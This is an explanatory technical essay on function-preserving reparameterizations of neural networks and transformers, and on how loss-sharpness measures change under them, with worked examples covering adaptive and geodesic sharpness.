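# Reparameterization invariance of the measures used in AI safety analysis

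## How one network can have many sets of weights

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights, which training adjusts to produce good outputs. Many different sets of weights give exactly the same output on every input. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) attributes a significant portion of the redundancy in modern networks to this. Some measurements of a network depend on which of these sets of weights it has. A measurement that returns the same number for all of them is called reparameterization invariant.

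AI safety researchers often measure a network's internals as well as its behaviour. For example, they measure how fast the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) rises when the weights change slightly, rank neurons by importance, or compute the angle between two internal directions. Some of these measurements change when the weights are rewritten, even if the network's behaviour stays the same.

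Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, gives the definition in symbols. Write f_θ for the function that a network computes with weights θ. A transformation T of the weights is function-preserving if

f_{T(θ)}(x) = f_θ(x) for every input x.

Physicists call this kind of freedom "gauge", and some of the machine-learning literature has adopted the term. A measure is invariant under a stated set of function-preserving transformations if none of them changes its value.

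Engineers routinely apply such transformations when shrinking models. Kim points to tools that even out the ranges of weights in neighbouring layers before rounding them to fewer digits, and to others that rotate the internal representation before deleting rows and columns. The evening-out and rotation steps change the weights without changing the function the network computes. Ordinary training also leaves the choice among equivalent sets of weights arbitrary. In eight public models that Kim checked, pairs of matrices that can trade scale with each other had unequal magnitudes, and balancing them required scaling factors between 0.837 and 1.077.

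### Neurons

A simple layer multiplies its input x by a matrix A, adds a list of constants b (the biases), applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix B:

y = B σ(Ax + b).

Each entry of the middle list is a neuron. Its incoming weights are its row of A, and its outgoing weights are its column of B. A common choice of σ is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

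Neuron permutation reorders the neurons in a layer. With a permutation matrix P, the change is A → PA, b → Pb, B → BPᵀ. It preserves the function because σ acts on each entry separately, so σ(Pz) = Pσ(z), and PᵀP is the identity. A layer of n neurons has n! orderings. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, note that reordering alone can make two otherwise identical networks look far apart in weight space.

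Neuron rescaling multiplies a neuron's incoming weights w and its bias by a positive number c and divides its outgoing weights v by c. For ReLU the proof is that ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) whenever c > 0, so

(v/c)·ReLU(c(w·x + b)) = v·ReLU(w·x + b).

A network with one input, two neurons and one output is enough to see this, and it will serve for worked numbers throughout:

y = 2·ReLU(x) + 0.1·ReLU(3x).

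Take c = 10 for the first neuron. Its incoming weight goes from 1 to 10 and its outgoing weight from 2 to 0.2, which gives the rescaled twin

y = 0.2·ReLU(10x) + 0.1·ReLU(3x).

At x = 1, the example network returns 2 + 0.3 = 2.3, and so does the twin. Both return 2.3x for any positive x and 0 for any negative x.

How well rescaling works in other networks depends on σ. Many language models use GELU, a smoothed ReLU equal to z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU(1) is about 0.841, but half of GELU(2) is about 0.977, so doubling the incoming weight and halving the outgoing one changes the output. At z = 4, the same operation changes the output by only about one part in thirty thousand. Rescaling is therefore approximate for GELU, and the approximation is good when a neuron's input is far from zero but poor when it is near zero. *Same Function,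 Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) leaves GELU layers out of its list of exact rescalings for this reason.

Most recent language models use gated layers such as SwiGLU, and there an exact version comes back. A SwiGLU layer computes

y = W_down [Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)],

where Swish is another smooth relative of ReLU and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The output is linear in W_up x. One can multiply a row of W_up by c and divide the matching column of W_down by c, and the two factors cancel, for negative c as well. The gate has to stay as it is, since Swish does not let a factor pass through.

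In general, reordering and rescaling neurons are the only transformations of such a layer that leave the network's output unchanged. A rotation that mixes neurons does not commute with a function applied to each neuron separately, so *GaugeQuant* (2026), which rotates weights to make rounding easier, cannot fully absorb a rotation of the hidden neurons into the weights. Attention has no nonlinear function in that position, so a much larger set of weight changes preserves the output.

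### Attention heads

A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector x of d numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Every layer reads this vector and adds its result back to it. The layers of neurons described above process each token separately, and attention layers carry information between tokens.

An attention layer has several heads. Each head computes a query q = W_Q x, a key k = W_K x and a value v = W_V x for every token, each a short vector of length d_h. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by a constant, is called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum, which yields positive attention weights that add up to one. The head averages the values with these attention weights, and a matrix W_O maps the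 average back into the residual stream.

Queries and keys enter this computation only through their dot product. Any invertible matrix Λ of size d_h can therefore act on the queries, provided that the keys undo it:

W_Q → ΛW_Q, W_K → Λ^{-T}W_K.

The proof is (Λq)ᵀ(Λ^{-T}k) = qᵀΛᵀΛ^{-T}k = qᵀk. The value and output matrices can also be transformed, by W_V → ΛW_V and W_O → W_OΛ^{-1}, where Λ need not be the same matrix as before. Averaging is linear, so Λ can be moved outside the average, where it cancels with the Λ^{-1} in W_O. Both are head transformations. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, proves them and adds that any biases must transform along with their matrices. Some papers give a narrower result. For example, François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, allow only rotations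 for queries and keys because they apply the same matrix to both. Applying the inverse transpose to the keys removes this restriction.

A head's Λ for queries and keys has d_h² free entries, so d_h² of the head's 2·d·d_h query and key weights are redundant. The same number of value and output weights are redundant if the value vectors also have length d_h. In the usual design with H heads of size d/H, Morrow finds that a fraction 1/(2H) of the attention weights is redundant, which is a sixteenth for a layer with eight heads. Reordering the heads also leaves the layer's output unchanged, because the layer adds up their outputs.

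Three features of current models shrink the set. One is rotary position encoding (RoPE), which encodes the distance between two tokens by splitting queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotating each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The logit becomes qᵀR(τ)k, where R(τ) is the rotation for a distance of τ tokens. Λ and its inverse now have R(τ) between them, so they cancel only if Λ commutes with R(τ) for every distance. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that if all pairs rotate at different speeds, Λ can only rotate each pair of coordinates by its own angle and stretch it by its own factor. Tran and colleagues reach the same set and give a short proof that these matrices preserve the logits, since plane rotations and stretches commute with R(τ). For a head with d_h = 64, the number of free parameters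 in Λ drops from 4,096 to 64. RoPE does not apply to values and outputs, so those keep the full set.

Grouped-query attention has a milder effect. Several query heads share one set of keys and values, so any matrix applied to the shared keys must cancel against every query head in the group. This leaves one choice of Λ per group instead of one per head.

Query-key normalization divides each query and each key by its own root-mean-square size before the dot product, then multiplies every coordinate by a learned gain. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) gives the formula. A general Λ changes the size of different queries by different amounts, and changing the keys cannot undo that. Sign flips are still allowed if they apply to the same coordinate in queries and keys. Rotations are still allowed among coordinates that have the same product of query gain and key gain, though RoPE, where present, restricts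 them further. Normalization also allows a change that plain heads do not, which is to multiply W_Q alone by a positive number without adjusting the keys. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) proves this in terms of the size of the token's vector, which is equivalent when there is no bias. The result is exact only without the small constant ε that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

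### The residual stream

Before a layer reads from the residual stream, a normalization step rescales the vector x to a standard size. RMSNorm divides x by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a gain. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates first, and may add a constant at the end.

With RMSNorm, one can rotate the whole stream, which is called a residual-stream rotation. The first step is to fold the gains into the matrices that come next, which changes no output. The second is to choose any orthogonal matrix R (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), replace every matrix W that reads from the stream with WRᵀ, and replace every matrix W that writes to it with RW, including the embedding, the table that supplies each token's first vector. R does not change the length of a vector, so the normalized stream changes from n to Rn, and WRᵀRn = Wn. The entire network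 must use the same R because all layers add to one vector. Models that use one table both for embedding tokens and for producing outputs may have to store two copies after the folding.

LayerNorm allows fewer choices of R. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, restricts R to orthogonal matrices with R1 = 1, where 1 is the vector of all ones. Such an R preserves the mean of the coordinates, so subtracting the mean before or after applying R gives the same result. van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, derives the same restriction together with the head transformations. In a stream of d dimensions, the restriction removes only d−1 of the d(d−1)/2 free parameters in R, leaving (d−1)(d−2)/2.

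Normalization also permits a uniform rescaling of the stream. Multiplying the embedding and every writing matrix, with its biases, by c > 0 changes the stream from x to cx everywhere, and the normalization divides c out again before any layer reads it. The cancellation is not quite exact because the divisor includes a small constant ε. If m is the mean square of the coordinates of x, the divisor becomes √(c²m + ε) = c·√(m + ε/c²), so the rescaling has the same effect as replacing ε by ε/c². With m = 1, ε = 0.00001 and c = 2, the normalized vector changes by about four parts in a million.

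The last transformation acts on the network's final scores, its logits for the next token. Softmax turns these into probabilities, and adding one number δ to all of them does nothing, since the factor e^δ appears above and below the fraction bar:

e^{u_n+δ} / Σ_m e^{u_m+δ} = e^{u_n} / Σ_m e^{u_m}.

Adding the same vector to every row of the output matrix shifts all the logits for a given input by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax probabilities. The logits themselves do change, so this reparameterization would fail the check in Kim's audit, which compares logits. Morrow uses the same identity to show that a bias on the keys has no effect in an attention head without RoPE, because it adds the same amount to every logit of a given query.

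### Whether the list is complete

One would like to know that no further transformations are hiding. For attention there is a theorem. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that the function-preserving transformations of standard multi-head attention are exactly these: one invertible matrix per head for queries and keys, one per head for values and outputs, and a reordering of the heads. In symbols the group is

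((GL(d_k))^h × (GL(d_v))^h) ⋊ S_h,

where GL(n) stands for the invertible n×n matrices, d_k and d_v are the lengths of the keys and values, h is the number of heads and S_h the set of their orderings. For models with RoPE, the matrices that commute with the rotations take the place of GL(d_k). Wang and Wang also tried it out on GPT-2 models from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Transformations in the group preserved the outputs to machine precision, and transformations outside it produced large errors.

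The theorem requires the weight matrices to have full rank and the heads to be able to produce sufficiently varied attention patterns. Tran and colleagues work with a similar theorem that requires the query-key products of any two heads to differ. The example network shows why such conditions are needed. Its two neurons switch on for the same inputs, so part of one neuron's contribution to the output can be shifted to the other. For example, y = ReLU(x) + 0.1·ReLU(13x) also equals 2.3x for positive x, but reordering or rescaling the original neurons cannot produce these weights. Similarly, two heads with the same query-key product average over the tokens in the same way, so part of one head's contribution can be shifted to the other. Tran and colleagues point out that such coincidences have probability zero for weights drawn at random, which is reassuring for attention but does not rule out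 near-coincidences in a trained model.

The theorem's symmetry group for a whole model is a product of separate groups, one for each layer, so each layer can change only in ways that leave its own input and output unchanged. This excludes residual-stream rotations, which change the input and output of every layer at once and preserve only the function of the whole network. The companion paper, Wang and Wang's *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (2026), describes the result more narrowly, as a characterization of the head-wise symmetries of attention, which is the safer reading.

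The counts agree with this. Wang and Wang find over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a 110-million-parameter transformer. Van Nierop finds 1,473,409 in the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads with d_h = 64 and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. The heads account for 12·12·2·64² = 1,179,648 of these. The remaining 767·766/2 = 293,761 come from the freedom to rotate the stream under LayerNorm. François and Ravera would not count these rotations, because they treat a change of basis in the stream as a change in how the tokens are represented, not as a redundancy in the parameters. But the embedding and the output matrix are also weights, and if they may change too, the rotation produces a different set of weights that computes the same function.

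### Symmetries and changes of coordinates

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "reparameterization": symmetries and changes of coordinates. A symmetry relates two points in one weight space that have the same loss. A change of coordinates gives two descriptions of one point. A rule φ translates the old numbers θ into new numbers ψ = φ(θ), and the loss function L becomes L̂(ψ) = L(φ^{-1}(ψ)). Examples include storing a variance as its logarithm and storing a list of weights as a length and a direction.

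The same pair of numbers can arise in both ways. Suppose somebody records the first neuron's incoming weight in units ten times smaller and its outgoing weight in units ten times larger. The example network's weights of 1 and 2 are then stored as 10 and 0.2, and the program converts them back before running the network, so it is still the example network. The rescaled twin's file also contains 10 and 0.2, but the program uses those numbers without converting them.

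Lengths behave differently in the two cases. A metric is a rule for measuring the length of a step in weight space, and most work uses Euclidean length without mentioning it. When the units change, a step that raises the incoming weight by 1 becomes a step of 10, and the metric has to scale it back down to keep its length the same. Kristiadi and colleagues show that apparent disagreements between two coordinate systems disappear if one writes the metric down and converts it along with everything else. This doesn't resolve the case of the twins, because they are two different points measured with the same Euclidean metric in the same units, so no conversion is missing. Kristiadi and colleagues leave symmetries of this kind to later work.

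The two notions overlap in a transformer, because rotating the residual stream both moves the weights to another point in weight space and describes the old activations (the vectors inside the running network) in new coordinates. Whether a measurement changes depends on where in the network one takes it. Yao and colleagues observe that transforming an attention head leaves the residual stream unchanged but can change the head's queries and keys by any invertible matrix.

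### The requirement

A quantity that depends only on the function a network computes has the same value for every network that computes that function. So a measure that changes under a function-preserving transformation is not a property of the function alone. Yao and colleagues prove this for claims about internal representations, and Karasan makes invariance under such transformations a condition of validity for any statistic interpreted as a property of the function. Kim adds that the failure is one of identifiability rather than precision, because the function does not determine the answer and more data or more careful arithmetic would not help.

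The largest weight is 3 in the example network and 10 in its twin, although both compute the same function. Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that the sharpness of the loss, which many people use, can also differ between networks that compute the same function. A measure needs to be invariant if it is used to support claims about the function, but a person may have good reason to measure something else, such as how the network will respond to further training.

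A measure can pass the test for one set of transformations and fail it for another. Neuron rescaling does not change the product of the first neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, which is 2 in both the example network and the twin. But the product is 1 in y = ReLU(x) + 0.1·ReLU(13x), which computes the same function, so it is not invariant under all transformations that preserve the function.

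## Sharpness of the loss, from ReLU networks to transformers

Training lowers the loss until the weights settle at or near a minimum, a point from which no small step lowers it further. A minimum is sharp if a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot, and flat if the loss barely changes. Researchers have mostly cared about sharpness because they hoped it would predict generalization, which is how well a network does on data it did not see in training. Sharpness is probably the best-known measure that changes under function-preserving transformations, and researchers have made many attempts to repair it.

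Several definitions are in use. Most start from the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss:

H_ij = ∂²L / ∂θ_i ∂θ_j.

The slope is zero at a minimum, so a small step δ raises the loss by about ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian of the loss. The largest eigenvalue of H, λ_max, is the largest curvature in any direction, so a step of length ε raises the loss by at most about ½ε²λ_max. The trace of H adds up the curvature over all directions, so random noise with standard deviation ρ in every weight raises the loss by about ½ρ²·tr(H) on average.

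Other definitions don't use derivatives. One is the highest loss in a ball of radius ε around the minimum, minus the loss at the centre. Another is the volume of the connected region around the minimum in which the loss stays within ε of its minimum value, so a larger volume means a flatter minimum.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) traces the interest in flat minima to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who argued from description length. If the loss tolerates small errors in the weights, one can store the weights with few digits, and a model with a short description has less room to memorize chance details of the training data. Another argument is geometric. The loss surface for new data differs slightly from the one for the training data. If the surface shifts a little, the loss stays low for a network in a wide valley but may rise sharply for one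 in a narrow valley.

For some time, experiments suggested that networks at flatter minima generalize better. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) reviews the main ones. Keskar and colleagues linked the worse test performance of networks trained on large batches to sharper minima, and Jiang and colleagues found a strong correlation between sharpness and generalization across many small image classifiers. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that lowers the highest loss within a small ball around the current weights, also worked well in practice.

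### What rescaling does to the Hessian

Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, incoming weights θ₁ and outgoing weights θ₂. Rescaling every neuron by the same factor c leaves the loss unchanged:

L(cθ₁, θ₂/c) = L(θ₁, θ₂).

Dinh and colleagues differentiate both sides. A derivative with respect to an incoming weight brings out a factor c on the left, so the slope at the new point is 1/c times the slope at the old one. For an outgoing weight it is c times the old slope. Differentiating again gives

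H(cθ₁, θ₂/c) = D·H(θ₁, θ₂)·D,

where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/c for every incoming weight and c for every outgoing weight. Curvature along an incoming weight falls by a factor of c², and curvature along an outgoing weight rises by the same factor.

Suppose the training set for the example network y = 2·ReLU(x) + 0.1·ReLU(3x) is the single input x = 1 with target 2.3, and the loss is ½(y − 2.3)². The network and its rescaled twin both fit this point exactly. When the error is zero, the Hessian of the loss is ggᵀ, where g is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, because the only other term is multiplied by the error. This matrix's only nonzero eigenvalue is the sum of the squared entries of g, which is also its trace.

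At x = 1, the derivative with respect to a neuron's incoming weight is its outgoing weight, and the other way round. For the example network g = (2, 1, 0.1, 3), so

λ_max = 4 + 1 + 0.01 + 9 = 14.01.

For the twin, y = 0.2·ReLU(10x) + 0.1·ReLU(3x), g = (0.2, 10, 0.1, 3), and

λ_max = 0.04 + 100 + 0.01 + 9 = 109.05.

By this measure the twin is almost eight times as sharp as the example network, although no input can tell them apart.

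At any minimum where the Hessian is not zero, rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. Some diagonal entry γ is positive, and the largest eigenvalue is at least as large as any diagonal entry. If γ belongs to an outgoing weight, rescaling turns it into c²γ, which grows without limit as c increases. If it belongs to an incoming weight, shrinking c has the same effect. The trace also grows without limit. Sharpness has a lower limit in the example, because a neuron with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v contributes w² + v², which is smallest when rescaling makes the two weights equal in size. Balancing both neurons this way lowers the largest eigenvalue from 14.01 to 4.6, so rescaling can give the same function any largest eigenvalue from 4.6 upwards.

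So if one minimum generalizes better than another, we can always rescale the better one's weights to make it the sharper of the two. Counting the large eigenvalues instead of looking only at the largest has the same problem. In a deeper network, Dinh and colleagues shrink every weight matrix except the one with the fewest weights, and enlarge that one to compensate. If the Hessian has r nonzero eigenvalues and the enlarged matrix has n weights, at least r − n eigenvalues grow without limit as the other matrices shrink.

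The worst loss in a ball fails for a more visible reason. One can shrink the incoming weights until they all fit inside the ball. The incoming weights of the example network, 1 and 3, have a combined length of √10 ≈ 3.16. Dividing them by 31.6 and multiplying the outgoing weights by 31.6 gives roughly

y = 63.2·ReLU(0.0316x) + 3.16·ReLU(0.0949x).

A step of length 0.1 can now set both incoming weights to zero. The output then drops to 0 and the loss rises to ½·2.3² = 2.645. Other steps of that length raise the loss even more. In the original example network, the worst step of length 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.07.

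Volume has the opposite problem, because it makes every minimum infinitely flat. If the example network's second neuron is held fixed and the first neuron's two weights are w and v, the fit is exact on the curve wv = 2 in the (w, v) plane. The loss stays below 0.005 in a strip around this curve, where wv is between 1.9 and 2.1. At a given w the strip's height is 0.2/w, so its area between w = 1 and w = 10 is 0.2·ln 10 ≈ 0.46. Between w = 10 and w = 100 the strip is ten times as long and ten times as thin, so its area is again 0.46. Each further tenfold increase in w adds the same area, so the total is infinite.

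The general proof by Dinh and colleagues has the same structure. They start with a small box inside the low-loss region and rescale it. If the two layers have different numbers of weights, rescaling changes the box's volume, and the right choice of c makes it as large as one likes. If the numbers are equal, the volume stays the same, but a large enough c moves the box clear of its old position. Repeating the step gives infinitely many separate boxes of equal volume, all in one connected region. (The local learning coefficient, a later measure, avoids the infinity by asking how fast the volume near the minimum shrinks as ε does.)

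One definition of sharpness takes the worst loss only within a randomly chosen subspace. Dinh and colleagues could not break it in plain ReLU networks, but it fails under weight normalization, a common technique that stores each weight vector w as a length s and an unnormalized direction u, with w = s·u/‖u‖. Multiplying u by any positive number leaves w unchanged. If u is very long, a step of fixed size hardly turns it, so the loss can be made to look arbitrarily flat in those coordinates, in every subspace.

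These constructions prove that the comparison is arbitrary in principle, but it may not be very far off for networks that people actually train. The scaling factors that Kim needed to balance eight public models would multiply individual entries of the Hessian by between about 0.70 and 1.43, far less than the hundredfold change in the twin. Still, an error of 30 or 40 percent is enough to reorder models whose sharpness is similar, and Kim's check covered only simple exchanges of scale.

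### Measuring steps relative to the weights

In the twin, an error of 0.01 in the outgoing weight 0.2 changes the output by 0.1. In the example network, an error of 0.01 in the corresponding weight of 2 changes the output by only 0.01. The difference disappears if one compares relative errors, since an error of one percent in either weight changes the output by 0.02. Kwon and colleagues built this into adaptive sharpness in 2021. It is the worst rise in loss when the limit on the step applies to each weight's change divided by that weight's size:

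S(w) = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with ‖δ / |w|‖ ≤ ρ.

The division goes entry by entry. In practice one computes this on small batches of training examples and averages the results.

Andriushchenko and colleagues give a short proof that it is invariant. Let s be a list of positive factors, one per weight, such that multiplying every weight by its factor preserves the function whatever the weights are. Neuron rescaling has this form. At the rescaled weights s⊙w, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, the permitted steps satisfy ‖δ / (s⊙|w|)‖ ≤ ρ. Write each of them as δ = s⊙δ′. The condition becomes ‖δ′ / |w|‖ ≤ ρ, which is the condition at the original weights. The loss after the step is

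L(s⊙w + s⊙δ′) = L(s⊙(w + δ′)) = L(w + δ′).

So the two maximizations run over the same set of δ′ and compare the same losses, and they have the same answer.

For a small radius ρ around a minimum, adaptive sharpness with ordinary length in the constraint is about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of a modified Hessian, with entries H_ij·|w_i|·|w_j|. In the worked example this amounts to multiplying each entry of g by its own weight. The example network's g = (2, 1, 0.1, 3) becomes (2, 2, 0.3, 0.3), and the sum of squares is

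4 + 4 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 8.18.

The twin's g = (0.2, 10, 0.1, 3) also becomes (2, 2, 0.3, 0.3), so the answer is 8.18 again.

The proof covers only transformations that multiply each weight by a factor. The network y = ReLU(x) + 0.1·ReLU(13x) computes the same function as the other two, but rescaling their weights cannot produce it. Its adaptive sharpness is 1 + 1 + 1.69 + 1.69 = 5.38, so adaptive sharpness is still not a property of the function alone.

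Adaptive sharpness also depends on the scale of a classifier's final scores, which affects its confidence but not its decisions. If a classifier already gets every training example right, multiplying those scores by ten pushes the usual cross-entropy loss towards zero, and adaptive sharpness falls with it. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also compute a version in which they divide each input's scores by their standard deviation.

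Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues proposed in 2021, is another repair of this kind. It builds on the trace of the Hessian and is invariant to rescaling of layers or neurons. It comes from an analysis that splits the generalization gap, the difference between test and training performance, into two parts. One part depends on how representative the training data are, and the other on how robust the network's features are to small changes. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) reports that relative flatness performs better than traditional sharpness measures.

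Another option is to keep sharpness and also penalize large weights. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives guarantees for a learner that minimizes the training loss, the sharpness and the weight norm together. The reasoning is that a rescaling which lowers sharpness often raises the norm, so the combination is harder to manipulate than sharpness alone. In the example network, however, the sum of the squared weights and λ_max are both 14.01, and in the twin both are 109.05. Sharpness and the norm therefore rise and fall together in this case, and their combination is no more invariant than either one alone.

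### Carrying the metric along

Adaptive sharpness replaces the Euclidean length of a step with a relative length, which is a choice of metric. Kristiadi and colleagues work out the general form. Let G be the matrix of the metric, so that a step δ has squared length δᵀGδ. They take eigenvalues, trace and determinant from G⁻¹H in place of H. Under a change of coordinates with Jacobian J (the derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old), the Hessian at a minimum becomes J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹, and the metric becomes J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹. Together they give

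(J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹)⁻¹ (J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹) = J(G⁻¹H)J⁻¹,

which has the same eigenvalues, trace and determinant as G⁻¹H.

If the example network is stored in different units, so that its first neuron's weights of 1 and 2 are recorded as 10 and 0.2, the trace of its Hessian is 109.05, the same as the twin's. But the Euclidean metric, converted to the new units, has diagonal entries of 0.01 and 100 for those two weights. Dividing the Hessian's diagonal entries by the metric's gives 0.04/0.01 + 100/100 + 0.01 + 9 = 14.01, which is the right answer because the network has not changed.

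For the actual twin, no units have changed, so the metric is still the identity and the largest eigenvalue of G⁻¹H is still 109.05. To cover symmetries as well, the metric must vary from point to point so that corresponding steps at equivalent points have the same length. The metric with 1/w_i² on the diagonal does this for neuron rescaling, and with it the largest eigenvalue is 8.18, the adaptive value.

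Dinh and colleagues also considered measuring a step by how much it changes the network's behaviour, rather than by its Euclidean length. Steps along a function-preserving direction then have length zero, so G has no inverse. In practice people add a small multiple of the identity matrix to G, but this brings back some Euclidean length, which rescaling changes.

### Tests on transformers

By 2023 it was reasonable to think that the early failures of sharpness came from rescaling and that an invariant version would do better. The evidence for one such version, adaptive sharpness, came from small image datasets. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on larger models, mostly transformers. They used Kendall's rank correlation τ, which is the share of model pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranges from −1 to 1. If flat minima generalize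 better, τ between sharpness and test error should be clearly positive.

Low adaptive sharpness was not a reliable guide to low test error in three sets of transformers. The first set was 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on the image dataset ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8 to 37.2 percent. The correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. The second was 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Adaptive sharpness did not distinguish the versions with the lowest test error, and flatter models consistently did worse on altered test sets, such as sketches of the same objects. The third was 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed used to fine-tune them on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.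 The correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a harder test where the errors ranged from 45 to 95 percent.

To test whether large datasets, or training that stops short of a minimum, explained these results, Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, and kept only those with at most one percent training error. Among convolutional networks trained with the same data augmentation, sharpness correlated with test error. Across all the convolutional networks, the correlation was 0.30 with normalized scores and −0.36 without. Among the transformers, it was weak or negative even when the augmentation was the same. Adaptive sharpness instead correlated with the learning rate, which helps generalization in some settings and harms it in others.

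Their analysis of a very small model is perhaps more damaging than these correlations. A diagonal linear network predicts with coefficients β_i = u_i·v_i, so multiplying u_i and dividing v_i by the same factor leaves its predictions unchanged, as with a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. With a suitable scaling of the steps, the average-case adaptive sharpness of such a network is the sum of the |β_i|, and the worst-case version is the largest |β_i|. Both measures are invariant and depend only on the function, but they can rank networks in opposite orders. For the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) both are 1, while for (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) the sum is 2 and the maximum is 0.5. The sum predicts generalization better if the true relationship involves only a few of the inputs, and the maximum does if it involves all of them about equally. Which invariant measure predicts generalization therefore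 depends on the data and can't be determined from the weights alone.

### The symmetry that adaptive sharpness misses

Da Silva and colleagues proposed a different explanation for the failure in transformers. When Andriushchenko and colleagues checked that adaptive sharpness was invariant in attention layers, they considered only multiplying the query matrix by a number and dividing the key matrix by the same number. A head transformation can use any invertible matrix in place of that number. Most of these matrices mix coordinates, and adaptive sharpness is not invariant to such mixing.

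A head with two coordinates shows the gap. Let W_Q and W_K both be the 2×2 identity matrix, and let both tokens have the vector (1, 0). The query and key are then both (1, 0), and their dot product is 1. Suppose the loss is half the squared difference between this dot product and 1. The derivative of the dot product with respect to the query's weights is the key, and with respect to the key's weights it is the query. Multiplying each derivative by its own weight gives (1, 0) twice, and the squares of these entries sum to an adaptive value of 2. Now rotate queries and keys together by 45 degrees. Both become (0.707, 0.707), and the products become (0.5, 0.5) twice, so the adaptive value is 1. The rotation has halved the adaptive sharpness, although the dot product is still 1 and no output has changed.

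The repair, geodesic sharpness, treats all the weights that a head transformation can reach from one another as a single point. The space of such points is the quotient of the weight space by the symmetry. Since a computer still has to work with actual weights, one needs a metric that gives corresponding steps the same length at equivalent weights. For a step (Δ_Q, Δ_K) in the query and key matrices, one choice is

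‖(Δ_Q, Δ_K)‖² = tr[(W_Q W_Qᵀ)⁻¹ Δ_Q Δ_Qᵀ] + tr[(W_K W_Kᵀ)⁻¹ Δ_K Δ_Kᵀ].

This metric is a matrix version of dividing each change by the size of the weight. Under W_Q → ΛW_Q, the step becomes ΛΔ_Q and the first term becomes tr[Λ⁻ᵀ(W_Q W_Qᵀ)⁻¹Δ_Q Δ_QᵀΛᵀ]. The outer factors cancel because the trace is cyclic. The key term works the same way, with Λ⁻ᵀ in place of Λ. In the two-coordinate head, this metric gives 2 both before and after the rotation. Da Silva and colleagues also tried a mixed metric that weights changes in the queries by the size of the keys, and changes in the keys by the size of the queries, which avoids inverting a matrix.

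With the metric fixed, geodesic sharpness leaves out the part of each step that only moves between equivalent weights. The remaining steps follow geodesics, the curves that count as straight under the metric, instead of ordinary straight lines. The sharpness is the largest rise in loss reachable along a geodesic whose starting velocity has length at most ρ.

A single neuron with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v illustrates this. Under the relative metric, raising w and lowering v by the same percentage only moves between equivalent weights, to first order. The measure therefore counts only changes that raise or lower both weights by the same percentage, and the geodesic is (w·eᵗ, v·eᵗ). With t = 0.1, the example network's first neuron goes from (1, 2) to (1.105, 2.210), and the twin's goes from (10, 0.2) to (11.05, 0.221). The product of the two weights is 2.443 in both cases. A straight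 line with the same starting velocity would take the first neuron to (1.1, 2.2), with a product of 2.42. Without the bending of the geodesics, geodesic sharpness reduces to existing adaptive measures, and da Silva and colleagues report that the bending matters for the correlations they find.

For attention layers, the paper uses a second-order approximation of the geodesics because it has no exact formula for them. The method also requires W_Q W_Qᵀ and W_K W_Kᵀ to be invertible. Trained heads do not guarantee this, so the paper adds a small constant to the diagonal of each matrix. The constant did not affect the results as long as it was small enough. For the parts of the transformer outside attention, the paper treats adaptive sharpness as the more suitable measure.

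They then compared the measures on many of the same models. The table gives rank correlations with the generalization gap, which for the diagonal networks is the test loss.

| Models | Adaptive | Geodesic, relative metric | Geodesic, mixed metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal linear networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| 72 CLIP models, ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| 35 BERT models, MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

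Accounting for the symmetry strengthened the correlation every time. Among the CLIP models, a correlation of −0.71 means that in about 85 percent of pairs, the model with the higher geodesic sharpness has the smaller gap, compared with about 70 percent for adaptive sharpness. The BERT result is weaker. With 35 unrelated models, chance alone produces correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.12, so the correlations of 0.28 and 0.38 are probably real, while 0.06 is consistent with noise.

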